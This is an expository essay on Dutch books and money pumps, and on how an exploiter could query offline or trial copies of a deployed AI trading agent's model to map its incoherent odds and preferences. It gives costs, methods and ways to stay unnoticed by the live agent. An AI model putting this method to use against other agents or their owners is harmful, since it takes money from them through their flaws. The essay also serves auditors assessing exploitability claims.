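# Mapping an AI agent's betting odds and preference inconsistencies by querying offline copies

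## What a Dutch bookie has to know

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable given the agent's preferences, that returns the agent to its starting position but with less money. Philosophers and economists use both mainly to argue about what rational belief and rational preference require. Both can also be used to make money, but an exploiter, who trades with the agent for profit, first has to find out the agent's prices and preferences. Philosophers had little reason to dwell on this practical difficulty.

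Learning a human target's betting odds and preference inconsistencies is slow and expensive. But an AI trading agent runs on a model, and anyone who can query the same model can question it thousands of times before making a trade.

### Betting quotients and Dutch books

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at the idea separately. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, and de Finetti had a full account of his version by April 1928, according to Gillies in *The subjective theory*. Both men took probability to be a particular person's degree of belief, and both chose to measure it with bets.

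A betting quotient is the price an agent treats as fair for a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, meaning the agent would as soon buy the bet as sell it at that price. For example, if an agent thinks 60 cents is the fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow, its betting quotient for rain is 0.6. Odds are another way to express the same thing. Someone who offers 3 to 2, putting up 3 to win 2, has a quotient of 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* (de Finetti, 1931) gives this conversion.

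Now suppose the same agent has a quotient of 0.5 for no rain. The exploiter sells it both tickets for 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Exactly one ticket pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. Either price could be reasonable on its own, and the loss comes only from holding both at once.

Gillies gives the general formula. If exactly one of n events must happen, the agent's quotients are q₁ to qₙ, and the exploiter sets the same stake S on each, then the exploiter gains

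S(q₁ + … + qₙ − 1)

whichever event occurs. When the quotients add up to more than 1, the exploiter sells the tickets. When they add up to less, S has to be negative, which means that the exploiter buys: at quotients of 0.4 and 0.5 it pays 0.9 for two tickets that are certain to bring in 1. An exploiter who had heard only that the agent's quotients "don't add up", and who guessed the direction wrongly, would hand the agent a sure profit.

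Other conflicts are harder to spot. Suppose an agent has these three quotients:

- 0.6 for rain tomorrow
- 0.7 for the train being late if it rains (a conditional bet, which both sides call off if it stays dry)
- 0.5 for rain and a late train together

These prices are inconsistent, though not obviously so. The probability of rain and a late train must equal the probability of rain times the probability of a late train given rain, which is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the agent prices the joint ticket at 0.5. The exploiter sells the agent the joint ticket for 0.5, buys the conditional ticket for 0.7, and buys seven tenths of a rain ticket for 0.42. If it stays dry, the conditional ticket is refunded and the exploiter keeps 0.5 minus 0.42, or 0.08. If it rains, the rain ticket pays 0.7 and the payouts on the joint and conditional tickets cancel, so the exploiter is again 0.08 ahead whether or not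 the train is late. To find this book, the exploiter has to know all three prices and notice that they are related.

A Dutch book is always possible against betting quotients that break the rules of probability and, at least when the number of bets is finite, only against those. Quotients that obey the rules are called coherent.

### Money pumps

To run a money pump, an exploiter uses the agent's choices. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much more. But the academic also prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. These preferences form a cycle. The academic pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another to swap C for B,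 and a third to swap B for A. The academic then has the original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

The dean in this story opens by saying that a little birdie has told him what the academic prefers. If he had needed to ask, he would have had to put three comparisons in a row to the academic, who would have had every reason to wonder why and might have noticed the cycle first.

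The dean also depends on the academic judging each offer as if it were the last. An academic who knows that all three are coming can reason backwards. At the third offer they would pay to get from B to A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they refuse the second offer, and the dean collects only one bribe, for a swap the academic wanted anyway.

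Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave contract A in place and end the matter. If the academic refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that too, he will offer C in exchange for A, with no bribe for either swap. The academic can see that they would take C at the last offer, so they would take B at the middle one, because they prefer B to C. The choice at the start is therefore between B and keeping A minus the fee. Since they prefer A to B by more than the fee, they pay to keep the contract they already had.

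Gustafsson wants to show that preference cycles are irrational even for people who look ahead. The dean's original order of offers fails against someone who looks ahead. The rearranged order fails against someone who considers each offer on its own, because that person sees only a request to pay for a contract they already have, and refuses. To choose between the two orders, an exploiter therefore has to know both the agent's preferences and how it reasons about a series of offers.

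### Announced odds and hidden ones

At a racetrack, the bookie posts the odds and the public decides which bets to take. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the philosophers' version reverses these roles, so the agent posts the odds and the clever "bookie" chooses among them. The name "bookie" obscures how much the agent reveals.

De Finetti's set-up favours the bookie about as much as any could. The subject has to keep a betting bank, say on a contest with several competitors. For each competitor he sets the price of a ticket that pays one lira if that competitor wins, and he must then buy or sell as many tickets at that price as the public wants. De Finetti writes that if the subject's prices are incoherent, he is sure to lose so long as his adversary knows how to exploit the mistake. The prices are public, so the adversary only has to do the arithmetic. In such arguments the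 bookie must not know more than the agent does, a condition that Rabinowicz makes part of the set-up, but he has the agent's prices from the start.

De Finetti and Ramsey wanted to measure belief, and they used betting to do it. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a subject for a betting quotient, and only afterwards chooses the size of the stake and which side of the bet to take. Gillies shows why the order matters with an example from the stock market. If you tell a share dealer that you want to sell 100 BP shares and ask what they are worth, he will name a figure a little below what he really thinks. If you say you want to buy, he will go a little above. He has reason to be honest only when he can't tell which you intend. The method also needs a willing subject, and Gillies grants that it would hardly work on someone totally averse to the experiment. De Finetti found willing subjects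 in his students and the porter, who gave him quotients on Italian football matches. The porter nearly always did best.

Gillies notes that real dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. This gap can protect an agent whose odds are incoherent. Suppose an agent has betting quotients of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, on tickets that pay $1 if they win. If it buys at 5 cents below each figure and sells at 5 cents above, it pays $0.55 + $0.45 = $1.00 for the two tickets. One of them must win, so the exploiter makes nothing, even though the agent's opinions are still incoherent.

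People can also refuse bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an agent free to do so need never suffer the loss. A refusal halfway through is worse for the exploiter than one at the start. If the exploiter has sold the rain ticket for 0.6 and the agent then refuses to buy the other one, the exploiter is left with an ordinary gamble, gaining 0.6 if the day is dry and losing 0.4 if it rains.

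People also learn to avoid being exploited. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. Say a person prefers a safe bet to a long shot, yet values the safe bet at $5 and the long shot at $8. An experimenter can buy the safe bet from them for $5, sell them the long shot for $8, and then let them swap it for the safe bet, so they lose $3 a round. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu made inconsistent subjects go through losing cycles like this. The subjects quickly began to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they kept doing so when given new bets. In later work by Cherry and Shogren, explaining money pumps with hypothetical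 examples was enough, without anyone having to lose anything.

These experimenters could force the trades, which an exploiter normally can't, and the money pump still stopped yielding money. Loomes and colleagues remark that in ordinary life open money pumping occurs mostly in confidence tricks. They suspect that simple rules, such as not answering unsolicited offers at the door, protect people there more than any consistency in their preferences does.

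### The knowledge barrier

The theory doesn't depend on any of this. An agent with incoherent betting quotients is open to a Dutch book even if no bookie knows about the incoherence, and Hájek notes that a bumbling bookie who didn't know the agent's prices could still sell it a losing set of bets by accident. But someone who wants to make a living this way can't rely on accidents. The knowledge barrier is everything an exploiter must find out about an agent before profiting from its inconsistencies, and it has five parts.

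1. The agent's prices. A person has good reason to shade them in front of anyone who might trade on them, and will answer only so many questions before getting bored or suspicious.
2. Which of those prices conflict. Given a full list, a linear program can find the book, but a list taken from a person is short and its entries date from different moments, so that an apparent conflict may be no more than a change of mind.
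3. How the agent reacts to a sequence of offers. With a person every rehearsal is also a performance: it costs real money, and it teaches the target what to look out for.
4. Whether the agent met in the market is the one studied. A trading desk may put a different person on the line, and even the same person comes back from a round of questioning (or of losses) somewhat changed.
5. What private instructions the agent carries. A broker may be working to a client's limit, or under orders not to deal in certain things at all, and will normally keep that from the other side.

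An exploiter that has every price can still fail if it lacks the second item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Kennedy and Chihara that an agent with incoherent odds may go unexploited, even when forced to bet, because making the book would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

Someone assessing a claim that an agent is exploitable can use the same list. Evidence that the agent's betting quotients add up to 1.1 is relevant to the first two items, but it doesn't show whether the agent would go through with the second trade or whether its owner has told it never to bet on the weather.

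The live agent is the deployed AI agent, which has its own instructions, tools and money and makes binding trades. A copy is any instance of the underlying model that someone can query without entering a real transaction. Each conversation with a copy, or session, starts with no memory of earlier ones unless somebody adds it, so a copy that loses an imaginary $60 in one session won't remember the loss in the next. Chu and Chu's subjects could remember their earlier losses. An exploiter could query copies to fill in a preference map, a record of the model's prices, probabilities and choices, without the live agent having any sign that someone was studying it. But a copy doesn't automatically come with the live agent's instructions, and the live agent may not even run on the model that the exploiter queried. The question is which of the five things an exploiter can learn from a copy, and whether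 those are enough to trade on.

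## Kinds of copy and the cost of querying them

An exploiter can obtain a live agent's model, or something like it, in four ways. The table ranks them by how closely the result matches the live agent. The agent's standing instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that the model reads before anything else.

| Copy | What the exploiter sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial account on the deployed product | The words and actions the agent chooses | The owner's private instructions, memory and budget |
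| The same model through a paid interface | The words the model chooses, and for some models their probabilities | System prompt, tools, memory, budget |
| Downloaded open weights | Everything inside the model, including the probability of every possible next word | System prompt, tools, memory, budget, and any text the provider adds |
| A similar model from the same family | Depends on how the exploiter reaches it | All of the above, and the model itself |

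Suppose a firm sells a betting agent and lets newcomers try it with play money. An exploiter with a trial account can't read the firm's system prompt, but the prompt affects every answer the exploiter gets, which isn't true of any other copy. The exploiter still won't learn that one customer has told the agent never to stake more than $200 on a match.

Through a paid interface, the exploiter gets the bare model and can type in a guess at the agent's system prompt. Providers sometimes add text too. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the interface for its Claude models automatically adds instructions, usually a few hundred tokens long, when a customer gives the model tools. (A token is a piece of text, three or four characters of ordinary English, and companies charge by the token.) A live agent on the same interface gets the same additions, but someone running downloaded weights would have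 to reproduce them.

Downloading a copy is possible only if the live agent runs on a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. The files can be very large. Those for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). But whoever has the files can read off the probability the model gives to any answer, no provider keeps a record of the questions, and nobody can withdraw the model.

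An exploiter who can't get a copy of the target model can query a similar one, but it is a poor guide to profit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning against the stated probabilities of fifteen models from several families, and the amounts varied about a hundredfold. Models from the same family may well be closer to each other, but an exploiter who can query only the target's sibling can't check how close the two are.

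With closed models, the exploiter usually sees only the words the model outputs. This matters less for prices, since the model can write out a probability such as 0.62. But when asked to choose between two bets, the model writes only "A", which doesn't show whether it would choose A every time or six times in ten. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gives to each possible next token, would help show this. Without them, the exploiter has to repeat the question. If the true rate is 60%, a hundred repeats will usually estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and a thousand to within 3.

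The leading closed models tend not to supply log-probabilities. According to a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requesting them from the GPT-5 series returns an error message that reasoning models don't support them. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for OpenAI-compatible requests lists them among the ignored settings. Reasoning models write out a train of thought before answering, so even exact odds on the final letter would hold only for that train of thought. The exploiter can't always turn the reasoning off, since OpenAI allows this for GPT-6 Sol but not for the more expensive GPT-6 Astra.

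"Grey-box" access means different things in different papers, so anyone assessing a claim that rests on it needs to know which meaning is intended. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view into the model, including log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the deployment's system prompts, tool records and stored documents, but not the model's internals. An auditor with the system prompt could read an instruction never to bet on the weather, which log-probabilities wouldn't reveal. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of leading models can often only send queries and read answers, at the developer's discretion. An auditor working for the agent's owner can at least ask for the system prompt.

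### What a fresh session makes possible

A copy can't learn from one session to the next, so the exploiter can ask a question, discard the session and ask again as often as it likes.

Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sixty days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions about overlapping ranges for each stock, each in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers. When they put all 14 in a single query instead, the inconsistencies almost vanished. A person answering 14 overlapping questions would also remember the earlier answers, and an exploiter has no way to make a person forget them.

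Every question was asked five times, and 95% of them got the same answer each time. The inconsistencies in this model's prices were therefore mostly not noise, and an exploiter could expect to find the same prices again. This test would be much less informative with a person, who may just be repeating their first answer.

Fresh sessions also let an experimenter change one detail and keep everything else the same. Andrews and Sarkar asked their two-stock questions twice, swapping the labels A and B. In another test they added a note from the supposed customer, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and the forecasts became less consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests specifying the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways, so that any difference in the answers must come from the description or from chance.

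Andrews adds that the number of possible tests, a nuisance with human subjects, may be an advantage with models, because questions and answers are so cheap. For example, fifty options make 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 questions if the exploiter tries each pair in both orders. A copy might infer from the wording of one question that somebody is testing it, but it can't accumulate evidence across questions if each is asked in a separate session. If a trial account remembers past conversations, the exploiter has to switch the memory off or keep opening new accounts.

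### The stake at which a map pays for itself

An early argument on an internet forum was that money pumping pays only if finding the cycle costs less than the cycle yields. Since people learn from their losses, an exploiter may get only a few rounds out of each cycle. If finding the cycle costs c and each of n rounds brings in g, the exploiter needs

n × g > c.

The academic with the three contracts lost $60 a round. A dean who had spent $364 to find the cycle would need seven rounds to make a profit, and the academic might well notice the losses before then.

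Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment gives a realistic size for a preference map. It used 14 questions, 5 repeats and 100 cases (each case is one stock on one day), for a total of 7,000 queries. If each query takes 1,500 input tokens, enough for sixty dated returns and a question, and 1,000 output tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, the whole map takes 10.5 million input tokens and 7 million output tokens.

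The average guaranteed profit on GPT-OSS-120B was about $0.002 per dollar staked, so the total stake needed to recover the cost of the map is that cost divided by 0.002.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 7,000 queries | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.15 / $0.60 | $5.78 | $2,900 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $91 | $45,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $364 | $182,000 |

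The first price is for Groq, the host that Andrews and Sarkar used, and comes from the *GPT-OSS 120B API Pricing Calculator*, where it was checked in July 2026. The price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, comes from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), and Anthropic publishes the price of Claude Fable 5.2, its leading generally available model. OpenAI charges slightly more for GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, so the map would cost $455 with that model.

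The break-even stakes for Kimi and Claude are probably too high, because they assume both models are as consistent as GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the fifteen models. Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent, had an average guaranteed profit of $0.1994 per dollar staked. Against a model that inconsistent, a $5.78 map would recover its cost at a stake of $29.

The cost depends heavily on the length of the reasoning. If every answer ran to the 8,192 tokens that Andrews and Sarkar allowed, the Claude map would cost about $2,380 and the break-even stake would be $1.2 million. If the model could answer with just a number, the map would cost about $88.

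An exploiter can also save money by submitting queries in a batch and collecting the answers later. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, and Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists a 40% discount. One pass may also be enough instead of five, since repeated queries mostly return the same answer, at least from GPT-OSS-120B. With both savings, the Claude map costs $36.40 and the break-even stake is $18,200. Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, and the 70 queries about each stock all begin with the same sixty returns. This caching doesn't let the model see earlier queries, and it doesn't reduce the cost of output, which is $280 of the original $364.

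The exploiter also does not have to bet on every case. In 6 of the 100, the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01 per unit staked. Betting only on those six could cut the break-even stake to a fifth or less, but the exploiter would still have to map all 100 to find them.

With margins this thin, a small gap between the agent's buying and selling prices can eliminate the profit. If tickets pay $1 and the agent buys them at 0.1 cents below its fair price and sells them at 0.1 cents above, a book that would have earned 0.002 per unit staked earns only 0.001, and the break-even stake doubles. With a gap of 0.2 cents on each side, the book earns nothing.

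How long a map stays useful depends on what is in it. An agent's prices for bets on tomorrow's stock returns are useless the day after, so the exploiter has to keep paying for new maps. A preference cycle like the academic's could last as long as the model does. The forum argument was also about a single victim, but many live agents may run on the same model. To the extent that their owners' instructions don't change the model's prices, one map works for all of them, and the exploiter can split the stake among them.

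### What raises the price

Providers limit how many requests a customer can make, with higher limits for larger accounts. At 50 requests a minute, 7,000 queries would take two hours and twenty minutes. That delay hardly matters when mapping lasting preferences, but a map of the agent's odds on tomorrow's stock prices has to be ready before the market opens. Andrews and Sarkar's experience suggests that these limits are a minor obstacle. About 1% of their 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B needed retrying, and rate limits caused roughly half of the retries. They put only 1,400 queries to each of the closed models, so their results are weaker evidence about querying those models in bulk.

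The provider sees all of these queries, although the live agent doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company retains data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Providers can slow down or suspend accounts that break their terms of service, for example by trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning. One reason to look for bulk querying is distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. Distillation usually takes far more text than 7,000 short forecasts, but a preference map consists largely of near-identical questions, and researchers have built detectors for such runs of queries.

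A provider can also pass a query to a different model. Anthropic reroutes many Fable 5.2 queries to less capable models when its cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag them. *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, an unofficial page on fable5ai.pages.dev about an earlier version, says that requests resembling distillation are also rerouted, which would matter more to an exploiter. Customers of the paid interface have to set up this rerouting themselves. A customer who did so without checking which model answered each query could end up with a map that mixes two models.

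Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model. OpenAI does this with two names in its cybersecurity range. So an exploiter should request a specific version, and an auditor should record which version produced the responses.

Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5 models. When a model disappears, the live agent has to move to another one and the map loses its value. An exploiter can lose access earlier, if the provider closes the model to new customers while existing ones can still use it. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new customers on October 31, 2026, two months before it planned to retire them. Even an open-weight model can disappear from a host. Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B* records that the company stopped offering the model on October 30 and recommends replacements from other developers,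 but these wouldn't help map an agent that still runs on the original. An exploiter who had downloaded the weights could still query the original model.

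## Eliciting prices and probabilities from a copy

In de Finetti's set-up, anyone who names a price has to trade at it, so a careless answer costs money. A copy has no money, and the session ends once it answers, so any method of getting a betting quotient from it must assume something about how a model behaves with nothing at stake.

### Asking for a number

The easiest method is to ask for a probability, as Andrews and Sarkar did, and treat the reply as the betting quotient. This assumes the model would both buy and sell bets at that number.

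An exploiter who can see a copy's log-probabilities can also use them to calculate its confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked models to reply "T" if they thought an event would happen and "F" if not. They divided the probability of "T" by the combined probability of "T" and "F". If a model gives "T" a probability of 0.45 and "F" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, its confidence is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

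This method doesn't need the model to report anything honestly, but it assumes that the model's chance of writing "T" equals its degree of belief. A model that thinks rain is 60% likely could reasonably write "T" every time, since rain is the better guess, and the exploiter would then record a price close to 1. Asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers has the same problem.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which reports that the confidence models state in words is less reliable than the confidence implied by their word probabilities, and more often too high. That comparison is about whether the models' answers are correct. An exploiter cares more about whether the model will trade at the odds its stated confidence implies, and an overconfident agent may well do so.

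### Offering bets at fixed prices

The exploiter can also offer the copy a ticket at a fixed price and ask only whether it accepts. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the most the copy will pay for it is 57 cents. The exploiter can find this figure by first offering the ticket at 50 cents, then halving the range of possible prices after each answer.

| Offer | Price | Answer | Highest buying price |
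|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | Buys | 50 to 99 |
| 2 | 75 cents | Refuses | 50 to 74 |
| 3 | 62 cents | Refuses | 50 to 61 |
| 4 | 56 cents | Buys | 56 to 61 |
| 5 | 59 cents | Refuses | 56 to 58 |
| 6 | 57 cents | Buys | 57 or 58 |
| 7 | 58 cents | Refuses | 57 |

Seven offers are always enough to find the highest price at which the copy will buy the ticket, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities and there are only 100 whole-cent prices from 0 to 99. With another seven offers, this time to buy the ticket from the copy, the exploiter can find the lowest price at which it will sell. These two limits are the copy's reservation prices.

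If the copy's highest buying price is 57 cents and its lowest selling price is 64 cents, it won't trade in either direction between those prices, so it has no single betting quotient. A Dutch book on a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket is therefore possible only if the agent's highest buying prices for the two tickets add up to more than $1, or its lowest selling prices add up to less than $1.

An agent with only a vague idea of the weather might pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, or for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and sell either for 70 cents or more. The buying prices add up to 60 cents and the selling prices to $1.40, so there is no Dutch book. But if pressed for a single probability for each event, the agent might say 0.55 both times. An exploiter with only those two numbers would expect to make 10 cents by selling the agent both tickets at 55 cents, but the agent won't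 pay more than 30 cents for either.

The two searches can also reveal an easier way to exploit the agent. If the copy will pay up to 64 cents for a ticket and sell one for 57, the exploiter can buy a ticket for 57 cents and sell it back for 64. This takes only one kind of ticket and no calculation.

The drawback is that this method needs many more queries. Replacing the 1,400 questions in one pass over Andrews and Sarkar's 100 cases would take 19,600 offers, raising the cost on Claude Fable 5.2 from about $73 to about $1,020 at the same length per query. Each offer depends on the answer to the previous one, so an exploiter using the batch discount would have to wait for seven batches in a row. Finding prices to the cent is also too coarse for a model as consistent as GPT-OSS-120B, which yielded an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Finding a price to a tenth of a cent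 takes ten offers, or twenty for both limits.

A single wrong answer can also spoil the search. If the copy in the example refuses the first offer by mistake, the exploiter will never try a price above 50 cents. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all seven will be right only 48% of the time.

This method assumes that the copy treats an imaginary offer as it would a real one. A copy that declines every bet because it disapproves of gambling gives the same answers as one that considers every bet worthless.

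For goods other than bets, researchers can infer prices from ordinary choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models a series of travel dilemmas and used a statistical model to estimate the weight of each feature in their choices. Dividing the weight on a view by the weight on a dollar of price gives the extra amount a language model will pay for the view. The language model never has to name a price, but the result is an average over many choices and may not predict any one of them.

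### Rewarding honest answers

Economists who want honest answers from people usually pay for them. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The best known charges the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes p and reports r, the expected loss is

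p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6 and 0.33 by reporting 0.9. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, the same person would do best by reporting 1.

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the subject reports the most they would pay for a ticket, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The subject buys at that price if it is no higher than their report, and otherwise there is no trade. The report affects whether the subject buys, but not what they pay. Suppose the ticket is worth 57 cents to them. If they report 70, they may have to buy at 65 and lose 8 cents. If they report 40, they may miss a chance to buy at 50 and gain 7.

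*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) says that subjects do best under this procedure by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. But *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites work on the procedure's failure with inexperienced people. It also cites a paper whose title describes the procedure as "not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods" (a ticket on the weather is a random good).

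A more basic problem with both schemes is that nobody can pay a copy. The exploiter can only describe the payment and hope that the model answers as if it were real. The squared-error rule also assumes that the model values each point of the score equally. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has any particular utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome.

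They also tested whether describing a reward changes a model's answers, by asking for medical probabilities with and without a warning that squared error would decide the score. The warning had little visible effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, whose answers changed about as much when the question was simply repeated. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller and weaker model, the warning typically shifted answers by 0.22, compared with a spread of about 0.10 between repeats. It may have been reacting to the extra text rather than to the promised score.

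In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their own answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were correct about 99% of the time, and those backed by tiny bets were correct much less often. The size of a bet was therefore a good sign of the model's confidence, even with imaginary money, but it doesn't show what the model would pay with its owner's money.

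### Noisy answers

Models often answer the same question differently in different sessions. In Yamin and colleagues' data, repeated answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, so a typical answer was roughly ten percentage points from the model's own average. If the answers are independent, the error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

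- 5 answers: about 0.045
- 25 answers: 0.02
- 100 answers: 0.01

Getting the error down to 0.002, the size of the average profit on GPT-OSS-120B, would take 2,500 answers.

The answers are independent only if the model reasons afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five trains of thought about each case, then sampled five probabilities from each train of thought. About half the variation came from differences between trains of thought. With a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging 25 answers that share one train of thought would leave an error of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 if the model reasoned afresh for each answer. An exploiter who saves money by reusing the reasoning will therefore overestimate how precisely they know the price.

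GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer each time it was asked a stock question, so averaging five answers made its odds only slightly more consistent. When the answers don't vary, more repeats add nothing, and the stated price can still be wrong if the model would not trade at it.

Averaging a copy's answers can also mislead. Suppose a copy answers 0.5 half the time and 0.7 otherwise. The average is 0.6, but the live agent will reason once and arrive at 0.5 or 0.7, so an exploiter planning a trade needs to know how often each price comes up. If the live agent quotes prices repeatedly, the exploiter could buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.7 without needing a preference map.

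### Whether models act on the odds they state

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that models state could be the beliefs behind their actions. They used four medical tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks came from real patient data, and the tasks on fever and crying in children came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, and repeated every question five times.

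In one session, the model output the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate session with the same facts, it output whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. These answers gave three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

Without assuming they knew what the models valued, the researchers asked whether any near-rational agent (one that tends to choose what it expects to be best, but with some randomness) could hold the stated probabilities and act as the model did. They proved that such an agent exists exactly when two conditions hold.

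The first condition is that the stated probability must include everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, then diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If those 20 are ill more often than the other 80, the model's decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

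All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much information the probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision. Adding the decision cut the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, though for two of those the margin of error included zero. Recalibrating the probabilities against the true outcomes didn't fix the problem, so an exploiter probably couldn't fix it by rescaling the model's answers.

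The second test went better. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with the weaker requirement that choices never shift the wrong way, and one, Llama on fever, failed. The stated probabilities generally pointed in the right direction but were incomplete.

Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes what it says, and the researchers note that a sophisticated model could misreport on purpose. They also found that models whose actions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily have probabilities that were consistent with each other. An exploiter wants a model that acts on incoherent odds.

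Pal and colleagues asked seven models for their probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then separately told them the market's odds and asked them to bet. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT-4o models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin at skewed odds, so they generally understood the task. If a model moved its estimate towards the market's odds after seeing them, that alone would make its bet smaller without switching sides. However, the sample betting prompt in the paper includes a worked example of a bet on "Yes" and none on "No", which may have pulled some models towards "Yes".

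Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, got a more encouraging result for an exploiter. They offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding problem and cost $1 for failing, and asked each model for its chance of success and whether it would accept. The decisions were roughly rational given the stated chances. But the model gave both answers in the same conversation, so it could refer to its stated chance when deciding, while Yamin and colleagues kept the two answers separate. After some failures, many models also turned down far more contracts, although their stated confidence had fallen only a little.

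Smolin and Wilder's newer results suggest that the gap is closing. They put the same decisions to nine models in several forms, including bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. Risking 1 to win 2 is equivalent to paying a third of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, so a risk-neutral agent should accept if it thinks the event is at least 33.3% likely. Weaker models often required better odds when the decision was framed as a bet, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, largely did not. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. The bets tested only buying, so they don't show the lowest price at which any of these models would sell.

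In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, the models with the least coherent odds tended to be the poorer forecasters. Weaker models' stated odds are also the worst guide to their bets, so the largest profits on paper may be the hardest for an exploiter to collect. A stronger model's stated odds are more reliable, but if the profit is only a fraction of a cent per dollar, a one-cent difference between the price the agent states and the price it will pay can eliminate it.

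A map of stated odds is therefore most useful for deciding which bets to try. The exploiter can ask for probabilities, work out a promising Dutch book, and then offer each of its bets to fresh copies at the intended price. A book with three tickets needs only three offers, plus repeats, whereas finding every reservation price to the nearest cent would take 42 offers. An auditor assessing a claim that an agent is exploitable should check whether copies were offered the actual bets. If the evidence consists only of stated probabilities, nobody has yet seen even a copy accept the losing bets.

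## Computing a guaranteed profit from incoherent probabilities

Once an exploiter has a copy's probabilities for a set of related events, a short calculation either finds the most profitable Dutch book against them or proves that there isn't one. The only other input is how the events are logically related. The calculation doesn't depend on which events happen, so an exploiter can run it before trading, and an auditor can run it on forecasts that won't resolve for years.

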